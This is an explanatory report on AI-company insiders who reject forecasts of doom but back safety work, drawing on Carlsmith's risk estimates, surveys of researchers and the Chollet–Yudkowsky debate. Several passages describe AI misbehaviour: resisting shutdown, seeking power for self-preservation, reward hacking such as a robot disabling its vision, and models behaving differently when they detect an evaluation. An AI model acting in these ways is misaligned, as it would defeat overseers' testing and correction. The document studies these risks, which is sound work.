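# AI company insiders who reject forecasts of doom but worry about how AI is deployed

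## What these insiders believe, and how it differs from forecasts of doom

People who work at artificial intelligence (AI) companies disagree about how dangerous AI is. Some think it could drive humanity extinct, and a few put the chance above one in ten. Others think such forecasts are wrong or far too confident, but still want their employers to test AI systems more thoroughly, refuse some uses and fund safety research. A *moderate insider* is someone who works, or until recently worked, at an AI company and who rejects high-probability forecasts of catastrophe but still supports safety work.

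Insiders reject forecasts of doom for two reasons. A *capability sceptic* doubts that AI will soon be as powerful as its promoters or its alarmed critics say. A *doom sceptic* may expect very powerful AI, perhaps within a few years, but doubts that it will lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of control. One person can hold both doubts, though many hold only one.

"Insider" here includes founders, executives, researchers and engineers. It excludes university critics and campaigners, even those who make similar arguments. Insiders are worth hearing separately partly because they see new models early. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in September 2026 that the big laboratories work with unreleased models weeks before the public does, and have early training data on future models months ahead. Insiders also have money at stake, which can bias their testimony in either direction.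 Axios noted that when a company racing to build the technology warns of catastrophic risk, critics hear hypocrisy or marketing. But a company also gains when its staff call the product manageable.

### The vocabulary

*Deployment* means putting a trained model to use, including deciding who gets it, for what purpose, and with what tests, limits and monitoring. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. A surveillance tool that does exactly what its buyer wants, for example, is aligned with the buyer, but selling it may still be a bad deployment decision.

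*Hype* means claims about what AI can do, or how fast it will change the economy, that go beyond the evidence. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines it strictly, as any performance claim, capability narrative or system description without empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Empirical support here means reproducible research whose results hold outside the original experiment. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) emphasises hype as an activity, in which news stories, keynote talks and social media posts generate the excitement they appear to report. On the 2024 definition, a prediction of extinction can be hype just as a sales pitch can, which is roughly what some capability sceptics allege. Whether a claim is hype depends on the evidence available when someone makes it, so hype can still come true a few years later.

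*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so an event can be an existential catastrophe even if people survive it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a long analysis from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) was 95% confident that if AI systems permanently took power from nearly all of humanity without people intending it, the result would be an existential catastrophe. The remaining 5% allows for the possibility that the future under those systems turns out well.

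A person's *p(doom)* is their own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. These estimates are hard to compare because they cover different outcomes and periods. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, also from September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, without giving a date. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gives extinction within ten years a chance of more than 10%. The median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5% within a century. Axios also lists several different events called doom, and a moderate insider can dismiss one but worry about another. They include terrorists using AI to design a biological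 weapon, a system that deceives its overseers and resists shutdown, and AI that improves AI faster than people can follow.

"Doomer" is an informal and often hostile label for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction. People use it loosely. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a journalist's introduction to interviews with Hinton and others, uses "AI doomers" for a small but influential community who think, put simply, that AI could get so good that it becomes bad. That definition would include many moderate insiders. Other writers reserve the word for people who consider extinction highly probable.

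### Four questions inside the word "sceptical"

A researcher who is sceptical about AI risk may have any of four questions in mind: how capable AI will become and how soon, whether a very capable system would seek power against human wishes, whether ordinary testing and correction would catch the problem if it did, and which harms deserve attention first.

People disagree about how capable AI is partly because their daily experience of it differs. Axios contrasted a mid-career manager, who uses AI mostly as a search engine and to improve emails and does not understand the hype, with an Anthropic data scientist who spends all day watching new models beat the most optimistic benchmarks. Carlsmith tried to define how capable AI would have to be to cause worry. The systems in his argument outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking or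 persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and model the effects of gaining power over people with reasonable accuracy. He estimated a 65% chance that such systems would become possible and affordable by 2070. An AI agent finished ahead of about 95% of the teams at one of the big cybersecurity contests of 2025, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Axios described dramatic advances over the following year in autonomy, hacking and the use of AI to speed up AI research.

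The case that a capable system would seek power rests on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. A system that plans towards an objective can work out that power helps with almost any objective. If its objective is faulty, people who try to correct it become an obstacle. Carlsmith compared this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup. Doom sceptics can dispute several steps in this argument, and Carlsmith raised some of the objections himself. Much valuable work may need no long-range planning, or collections of specialised systems may do it, and he gave a 20% chance that developers would have no strong incentive to build planning systems. He thought it plausible that selecting hard against visible power-seeking during training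 would do much to prevent it. He called the popular comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a cleverer species, suggestive but far from conclusive, because people have a good deal of control over how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees had none over human evolution.

Carlsmith expected standard tests to reveal many alignment problems before release. He also expected smaller failures to come first, such as systems stealing money or seizing a piece of infrastructure. After such incidents, companies recall products and governments write laws. He cited the retreat from nuclear power after well-known accidents as a precedent. This process of correction can fail if capabilities rise too fast for anyone to learn from the early failures, if caution makes a developer's systems perform worse and its rivals will not accept the same loss, or if a system behaves well until it can misbehave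 without being caught. The last possibility is now less speculative. Some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour to suit, according to AAP's release for the annual International AI Safety Report. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, though the finding does not show that any model seeks power.

Probabilities alone don't settle which harms should come first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on the guidance of more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes risks that are already causing documented harm from those that are uncertain but could be severe. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still work on fraud or biased software, because those problems have victims today and she knows how to make progress on them, while someone who puts it at 1% may still consider it the top priority because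 everyone's life is at stake. Arguments over these priorities turned bitter in 2023, when researchers who study present harms complained that open letters about future AI drew attention away from damage the industry was already doing.

### A worked example

The first three questions combine into a simple product. The figures that follow are invented, purely for illustration:

Risk = P(very capable AI soon) × P(it seeks power, if capable) × P(it is not caught, if it does)

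| | Very capable AI soon | Seeks power, if capable | Not caught, if it does | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 5% | 50% | 50% | 1.25% |
| Person B | 90% | 5% | 30% | 1.35% |
| Person A, after the news | 95% | 50% | 50% | about 24% |
| Person B, after the news | 95% | 5% | 30% | about 1.4% |

Suppose Person A is a capability sceptic, who doubts that very capable AI will be built soon, and Person B is a doom sceptic, who doubts that it would cause a catastrophe. They give almost the same p(doom), so they seem to be allies. Then a laboratory publishes a result that convinces them both that very capable AI is close. A's estimate rises nineteenfold, while B's hardly changes. Both have reasoned consistently. A's estimate was low because A thought nobody would build a powerful system soon, and A was never particularly confident that such a system would be safe.

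Different news would reverse their positions. If experiments persuaded both that half of all very capable systems would seek power, B's risk would rise to 13.5% and A's would stay at 1.25%, because A already assumed this. So knowing that someone has a low p(doom) tells us little about what would change their mind.

B's steadiness in the table is also a little too convenient. A more capable system may be better at hiding its behaviour from testers, in which case news that raises the first factor should also raise the third. A doom sceptic who leaves the later factors unchanged as capabilities grow needs a reason, such as evidence that testing methods are improving at least as quickly.

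Carlsmith used the same method for a real estimate, with six premises. He gave 65% to the systems becoming feasible by 2070, 80% to developers having strong incentives to build them, 40% to aligned systems being much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy, 65% to some deployed systems seeking power and doing more than a trillion dollars of damage, 40% to this growing until humanity permanently loses power, and 95% to that outcome being an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these gives about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Faster progress alone is unlikely to explain that increase, because raising the first premise to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives only about 8%.

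Carlsmith attached several warnings to the method. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have really come true, so they tend to treat the later ones as less connected to them than they are. Splitting an argument into more steps usually produces a lower number, because few people like to assign 99% to anything. Catastrophe could also happen in ways the premises don't cover, so the product of their probabilities is a lower bound. Carlsmith's own low-end and high-end figures gave answers from about 1% to about 40%, a range so wide that the list of premises is more useful than the total.

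### A safety agenda that did not need extinction

By June 2016, researchers at the laboratories had a way to work on safety without settling any of these questions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out five research problems for machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. Three of its six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. The others were John Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley.

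Their subject was accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective; or know the right objective but find it too expensive to check often; or get the objective right and still see harm because the system learned from too little data or the wrong data. A fictional robot that cleans offices supplies the examples:

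- *Negative side effects.* The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, and nothing in its objective mentions vases.
- *Reward hacking.* Rewarded for seeing no mess, the robot switches off its own vision or covers the mess up.
- *Scalable oversight.* The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask a human about every object it finds.
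- *Safe exploration.* The robot should try out mopping strategies, but never a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- *Distributional shift.* Methods that the robot learned on a factory floor, harsh chemicals included, do damage in an office.

The problems are harder than the example of the robot suggests. One obvious way to prevent side effects is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, based on how far the room's present state is from its starting state. But that penalty gives the robot a reason to resist all change, including changes that people make. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing. That also fails in some cases, because doing nothing is dangerous when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues offered such ideas as starting points for experiments.

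They also explained why they left out extreme scenarios. Public discussion of accidents had focused on *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. They thought "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so could lead to imprecise speculation. In Google's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) likewise described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative".

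These insiders still allow for existential risk. In *Transcript*, a conversation that Conn (2016) published for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, Amodei said he did not rule out that people might eventually face the extreme scenarios. He called his difference with those who worried about them "more tactical". He thought such scenarios would result from reward hacking or side effects in a system more powerful than humans, and that the way to learn about these problems was to test for them in existing systems, adjust and test again. His examples were mundane or embarrassing: a speech recogniser that did well on unaccented American voices and terribly on others, and the Google photo software that had labelled people of colour as gorillas. Christiano wrote in 2026 that he expects humans to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment becomes more robust.

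Amodei told Conn's listeners that Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term fears about AI, had praised the paper, and that researchers who held those fears had mostly welcomed it too. People who doubt that AI will become highly capable could accept its agenda because today's systems already fail in the ways it describes, and people who doubt forecasts of doom could accept it because it treats failures as problems engineers can find and fix. The agenda's weakness is that it depends on failures showing up in testing.

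### One sentence in 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Meta's leaders did not sign it, but the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei, by then at Anthropic.

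The sentence contains no probability, no date and no account of how extinction would happen. Somebody with a p(doom) of 1% could honestly sign it. Its organisers mainly wanted to make the subject easier to discuss. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that, according to the preamble, people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, mentioned immediate harms such as misinformation and malicious use, but he asked for global action on the scale of the effort to prevent nuclear war.

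The two documents imply different remedies. If the danger is accidents, the remedies are better objectives, better tests, closer monitoring and more care over who gets a system and for what. A company can start on all of these now, by itself, with its existing products. If the danger is extinction, and especially if testing might miss it, better products may not be enough. The natural remedies are then to slow or limit development, which takes governments and probably treaties. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed an outright ban on superintelligence. Taking the risk of extinction seriously doesn't logically require going that far, and Amodei kept building AI after signing the sentence.

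Moderate insiders mostly favour fixing products and practices, and they have support outside the companies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for resilience as the main defence against catastrophic risks. They warned that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Much of the appeal of product fixes is that little is lost if they prove unnecessary. But they depend on every serious competitor making them, and Carlsmith, for one, was pessimistic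 about that.

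## What surveys of AI researchers show

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that came close to asking AI researchers about both parts of the moderate view, that forecasts of doom are overdone and that safety work is still worth doing. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. About 66% of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Forty-three percent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, while 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

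Field did not publish how many agreed with both statements. But the two shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of the sample agreed with both, and as many as 43% may have.

The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we can always turn off a system that behaves badly. They also wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Field defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge spontaneously, and thought that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The clusters describe which answers tended to go together, but at least a fifth of the sample agreed both that catastrophic risks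 were overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them.

The averages for each occupation show the combination most clearly in industry:

| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
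| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The industry group was the most inclined to call the risks overstated, but also the least inclined, even compared with the safety researchers, to call safety work a waste of time. On average, its members did not trust that AI could simply be switched off. They doubted that existing methods would lead to AGI, which suggests that they were calm about the risks partly because they were sceptical of AI's capabilities.

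The industry group is very small, though. Sixteen per cent of 111 is about 18 people, and the averages probably come from only 14, because every industry average in the table is a whole number divided by 14. With 14 people, one person moving from "agree" to "strongly disagree" shifts the average by 0.21, and the gap between industry and academics on "overstated" is only 0.30. "Industry" also covers any company that employs machine-learning engineers, so few of these people, perhaps none, worked at a leading AI laboratory.

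### Worries about how people use AI

A far larger survey from University College London (UCL) supports the claim that researchers also worry about how AI is deployed. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues report that they invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and kept 4,260 responses for analysis. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The first results appeared in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), which emphasised how much researchers disagree.

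The team asked one open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They read 3,718 answers and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, giving some answers two or three labels. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, then misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and the effect on jobs at 7.1%. Hype, at 5.1%, worried more people than existential risk, at 3.4%. Almost a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

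One respondent worried about "how people deploy way more 'stupid' AI for their own benefit", rather than about a rogue superintelligence like those in films. The people to fear, in this respondent's view, included armed forces and "profit-hungry corporations". Several insiders in later sections would say much the same.

The 3.4% is a slightly narrow count, since a further 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control, and 1.0% the loss of human agency. Even with no overlap, the three categories total only 8.4%, less than malicious use alone. Karanam, who did most of the coding, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few of those who feared misuse described a specific case. They often didn't say who would do what to whom, or whether the harm would be deliberate. The answers therefore show that researchers are uneasy about deployment, but not which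 deployments they would stop.

People who worked in firms were more likely than academics to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%) and to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. But according to Karanam, about the same share in industry as in academia named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues also found that two-thirds of the whole sample thought the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects in the world. Among AI researchers, 87% believe AI's benefits at least balance its risks.

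Beliefs about capability made a bigger difference than employer did. About half of the respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and a quarter disagreed. Among those who agreed, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment and 2% about hype. Among those who disagreed, 1% worried most about existential risk or alignment and 10% about hype. These results are consistent with many of the unworried being capability sceptics, and suggest that their answers could change as AI improves, as Person A's did in the worked example above.

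### A top worry is not a probability

These results seem to clash with the best-known survey in the field, run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers collected in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. It may seem odd, then, that only about 3% of researchers name this danger as their main worry.

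AI Impacts asked for a probability, while UCL in effect asked for a ranking and recorded only the top item. The researcher in the previous section who puts extinction at 10% but works on fraud could honestly answer "10%" to AI Impacts and "fraud" to UCL. She would then count towards the 40% in the AI Impacts survey and the 97% in the UCL survey.

The ranking therefore doesn't distinguish someone who thinks extinction is impossible from someone who thinks it fairly likely but worries more about something else. Karanam's title, which continues "Our survey suggests not", claims more than the question can support. Probability estimates, in turn, don't show how much a person cares about the outcome or would do to prevent it.

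When AI Impacts asked about concern, its results were much like UCL's. Respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. The figure was 73% both for dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses and for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Respondents also rated how likely the most advanced AI systems in 2043 were to have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to gain power, the trait on which the argument from instrumental convergence depends, was the only one with a median rating below an even chance.

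In the AI Impacts survey, too, some researchers combined a low estimate of the risk with support for more safety research. The median probability given for an extremely bad outcome was 5%, so at least half of the respondents gave 5% or less, and 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Grace and colleagues put the safety question to a random part of the sample. If that part resembles the rest, at least a fifth of the researchers hold both views, the same minimum as in Field's figures. It is debatable whether 5% counts as rejecting doom, since few people would board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing, but it is well below the forecasts that moderate insiders usually argue against.

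Each team has criticised the other's method. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for forecasts implies they have privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are. In *FAQ*, Grace (2025) replies that policy depends on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down. She adds that the UCL team got usable answers from only about 4% of the people it contacted, compared with 15% for her team, and did not report checking whether respondents differed from non-respondents. AI Impacts paid its respondents $50 each, kept its invitation vague and compared the backgrounds of respondents and non-respondents.

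Grace's survey is the more careful of the two, but its percentages are not robust. In another study, which she and her colleagues cite, college graduates estimated the risk from AI nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace doubts that this undermines her results, since someone who meant one in a million would round to 0% or 1%, not 5%. She concedes that the wording, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", leaves unclear how many respondents had literal extinction in mind. It is safest to conclude that a large share of AI researchers take the possibility seriously, and to put little weight on the exact figure.

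### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Field concluded that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Respondents who were more familiar with the term were less likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

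The evidence that familiarity with AI safety ideas makes researchers more worried about catastrophe is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated is −0.23. Squaring that gives about 0.05, so differences in familiarity account for roughly 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already fear a catastrophe have more reason to read about it. The sample may also have strengthened the correlation, since most of the safety researchers came from an AI safety fellowship and so were bound to know the vocabulary and likely to be worried.

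Conversely, Field found that the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning. The same reasoning would suggest that fear of AI comes from not knowing how the systems work, as doom sceptics often say, but a correlation is not enough to establish either conclusion.

Field also included something closer to an experiment, in which participants read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the nine statements again. One text was by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that advanced AI could be dangerous, and another was a *Wired* article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between the groups were too small to be reliable. This result doesn't support the explanation, but it doesn't refute it either, because reading for five minutes is very different from knowing a literature.

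The AI Impacts survey provides a better test because it is much larger. Respondents reported how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "very little" or "a little" gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole sample. According to Grace, people who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. The question did not measure knowledge of technical terms. Still, the answers suggest that ignorance is not the main reason for low concern, since people who had hardly considered the subject were not clearly less worried.

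Some doubters know the subject thoroughly. In 2022 eight members of DeepMind's alignment team went through a well-known list of arguments for doom and disagreed with many of them. Boaz Barak, who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, expects fast progress but not catastrophe. Unfamiliarity may well explain why a typical conference author is unconcerned, but it cannot explain the doubts of people who work on alignment for a living, whose reasons need answering one by one.

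### What staff at the leading companies think

None of these surveys isolates the people this report is about. AI Impacts comes closest with its industry respondents, whose median estimate of existential risk was also at least 5%. But industry workers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents in the samples Grace and colleagues compared. In the UCL sample, 77% worked in universities or research organisations.

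For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at leading AI companies and four who used to. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Most of the current company researchers saw a fairly clear path to it, while academics more often saw major obstacles. A former company researcher attributed the difference to seeing progress firsthand, including seeing earlier arguments that it would stall proved wrong. Others pointed out that people who expect this automation are more likely to join these companies, and that companies have reason to exaggerate because they need to please investors.

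The interviews suggest that capability scepticism is less common inside the leading companies than outside them. They provide little evidence about doom scepticism, though one company researcher thought the change would be gradual and visible. The 25 interviewees were not a random sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, looked for those who had published on the subject, and found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations.

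In wider panels, experts' worries are still spread across many risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 types of AI risk concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If the experts had chosen at random, 12.5% would have picked each risk, so even the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as chance would predict.

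The large surveys are becoming dated. Grace wrote in October 2025 that results from a 2024 round were "coming soon", but AI Impacts had not posted them on its blog by May 2026. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) compares the answers of 241 AI models with those of human researchers. For the human answers it still uses 1,321 responses, the same number that AI Impacts received to that question in 2023.

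The age of the data matters most for the capability sceptics, since a researcher who was calm in 2024 because AGI seemed remote may not be calm now. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and experts have since underestimated AI progress on at least one test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems, years earlier than predicted, though the comparison is not exact because the problems change over time.

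Dash (2025), a software entrepreneur and writer, argues in *The Majority AI View* that most technical workers in the technology industry see language models as useful but absurdly over-hyped, and want people to treat AI as a normal technology. He reports that "virtually 100%" of the tech experts he talks to agree. This evidence is anecdotal, and his acquaintances are probably more like him than like the industry as a whole. His claim also covers technology workers in general, few of whom work at leading AI laboratories, and it concerns hype rather than extinction. Dash also thinks that people hide this opinion for fear of damaging their careers. If he is right, public statements would undercount people who are sceptical of AI's capabilities, and only a confidential survey could show by how much.

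There is no representative survey of staff at the leading companies, so nobody can say whether moderate insiders are a majority there or a vocal few, or whether safety teams differ from the engineers who build the products. Claims about what colleagues privately believe, such as the safety researcher Samuel Marks's claim about senior staff, are equally hard to check. Surveys of other researchers could either overstate or understate how worried company staff are. People who think AI will soon be powerful are more likely to join a leading laboratory, which should make its staff more worried than the average researcher. But some of those who think it will be catastrophic refuse to join or resign, which should have the opposite effect.

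## Two warnings from inside Google, 2018 to 2021

Some of the first insiders to warn about deployment worked at Google. François Chollet, who created Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, argued in 2017 that AI would not suddenly outpace its makers. A few months later he argued that the real danger was the systems that choose what people read. His main target was Facebook, and he stayed at Google until 2024. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team, helped write a paper in 2020 about the harms of large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots. Google was building such models itself, and both had left the company within months.

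### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Each machine could build a better one, and human intelligence would be "left far behind" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Good called this an *intelligence explosion*. Many forecasts of doom rely on it, because it would leave people little time to notice and correct mistakes.

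In his essay, first called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* and later *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet disputed the idea that intelligence is a property of a brain, which a clever enough designer can increase. He argued that every intelligence is specialised, because no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. An octopus's intelligence suits the life of an octopus, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a week. Children who grow up without human culture do not develop human intelligence. He therefore compared improving the brain alone to speeding up one conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more.

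Chollet then argued that people with exceptional IQs don't solve problems that have defeated everyone else, or take over the world, as they perhaps would if brainpower were the main limit on what someone can do. He concluded that their surroundings hold them back, and that most human problem-solving ability is stored outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. He thought that no single person could build an AI smarter than a person. Civilisation might do it eventually, but he thought the resulting AI would be no more able than one of us to build its own successor alone.

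His last argument was that self-improving systems already exist and do not explode. Money earns more money, and empires use conquered resources to conquer more. Science produces tools that speed up science. Yet each meets bottlenecks and resistance, and Chollet claimed that scientific progress has been roughly linear even though the number of scientists and the quality of their tools have grown enormously. He denied that any complex real system follows the rule

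X(t + 1) = a × X(t), with a > 1,

in which a quantity grows by the same proportion in every period.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had done much to popularise the idea of self-improving AI, answered Chollet passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. He pointed out that the theorem about all possible problems averages over worlds with no patterns. In our world the past resembles the future, so a method that is good at finding patterns will be useful almost everywhere. Humans are specialised too, but their abilities are broad enough to have got them to the Moon. He also argued that differences among people are weak evidence of what a machine could do, because all human brains share nearly the same design. By the same reasoning, someone who studied only the cleverest chimpanzees could conclude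 that humans can't build rockets.

These replies are persuasive. Yudkowsky's answer on bottlenecks is weaker. He cited the world economy, which has grown exponentially despite them, and AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself in three days to play Go far better than any human. But Go has fixed rules and an instant, certain result, so a program can practise millions of times at little cost, whereas AI research needs experiments that take time and expensive computers. Yudkowsky allowed for this, guessing that making AI researchers think 1,000 times faster might speed up progress only 50 times. He also agreed that recent scientific progress had been roughly linear, though he blamed bureaucracy.

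A toy model with invented numbers illustrates the dispute. Suppose each step of progress in AI takes twice as much research as the one before, and the first step takes a year. If each step lets AI raise the amount of research done per year by half, the second step takes 16 months and the third 21, so progress slows down. If each step doubles the research done per year, progress continues at one step a year, the linear progress that Chollet described. If each step triples it, the second step takes eight months and the third just over five, and the steps keep getting shorter until something else, such as a shortage of chips, limits progress. A feedback loop therefore speeds up progress only if AI's contribution to research grows faster than the difficulty of the problems.

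Nobody had measurements of this in 2017. According to Salvaggio, the evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had made as much progress in one year as they would have made in two at the earlier pace, and attributed 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. That counts against Chollet's claim that better artificial brains would make no real difference to the pace, and fits only the third version of the toy model, in which progress speeds up. But an explosion would require the pace to keep rising after this single doubling. The estimate is also hard to check, because Anthropic, which commissioned the report shortly before selling shares to the public, redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. Experts still disagree about what comes next. In September 2026 Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could trigger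 an intelligence explosion, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*. A day earlier the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) had made the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*

### The news feed as a feedback loop

In March 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Chollet responded with a series of tweets, which Elloi (2018) copied to a mailing list as *Please show some conscience*, and then with a longer essay, *What worries me about AI*. He saw that people were spending more of their lives consuming information online while AI was getting better at choosing that information for them. According to Shivar's *Understanding Persuasion in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chollet worried about how companies and governments would use AI, rather than about AI itself.

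He described a loop:

1. The system observes a user. It records what she reads, likes, shares and writes, and infers what she believes and how she feels.
2. It chooses what to show her next.
3. It measures the effect, by checking whether her opinions or behaviour have moved towards the goal that its operator set.
4. It adjusts its choices and starts again.

Engineers call this reinforcement learning, training in which a system tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward. Here the system learns to control the user's mind. It doesn't need a theory of psychology or desires of its own, because it will find what works through trial and error on two billion people. It may also be perfectly aligned with the company that runs it.

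Chollet listed some of the ways the system can influence a user's opinions. It can attach an opinion to symbols of a group the user already identifies with. It can direct her unwelcome posts mainly to people who will attack them, and her welcome posts to people who will praise them. It can fill her feed with friends who hold the desired view, making the view look more common than it is. It can also find the arguments that changed the minds of people like her.

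*Algorithms at your service, not you at theirs*, a summary of the essay, reports Chollet's view that AI can safely serve as our interface to information if it is well designed. He thought users should be able to see the algorithm's goal and change it, for example by telling a feed to help them learn a subject instead of keeping them scrolling. He was blunter with fellow researchers in a tweet about Facebook, quoted in VentureBeat's *Google's François Chollet*: "If you work in AI, please don't help them."

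Chollet was in an awkward position to say so because he worked at Google, which competes with Facebook for advertising and owns YouTube, which also recommends content by predicting what will hold people's attention. In Nautilus' *Is Facebook Really Scarier Than Google?*, he replied that only Facebook combined an opaque news feed, large experiments on users' moods and opinions, and an election scandal. The Verge's *If Facebook controls your mind, so do a lot of other tech* called that distinction weak and argued that he exaggerated the power of AI and underestimated how hard it is to change anyone's mind.

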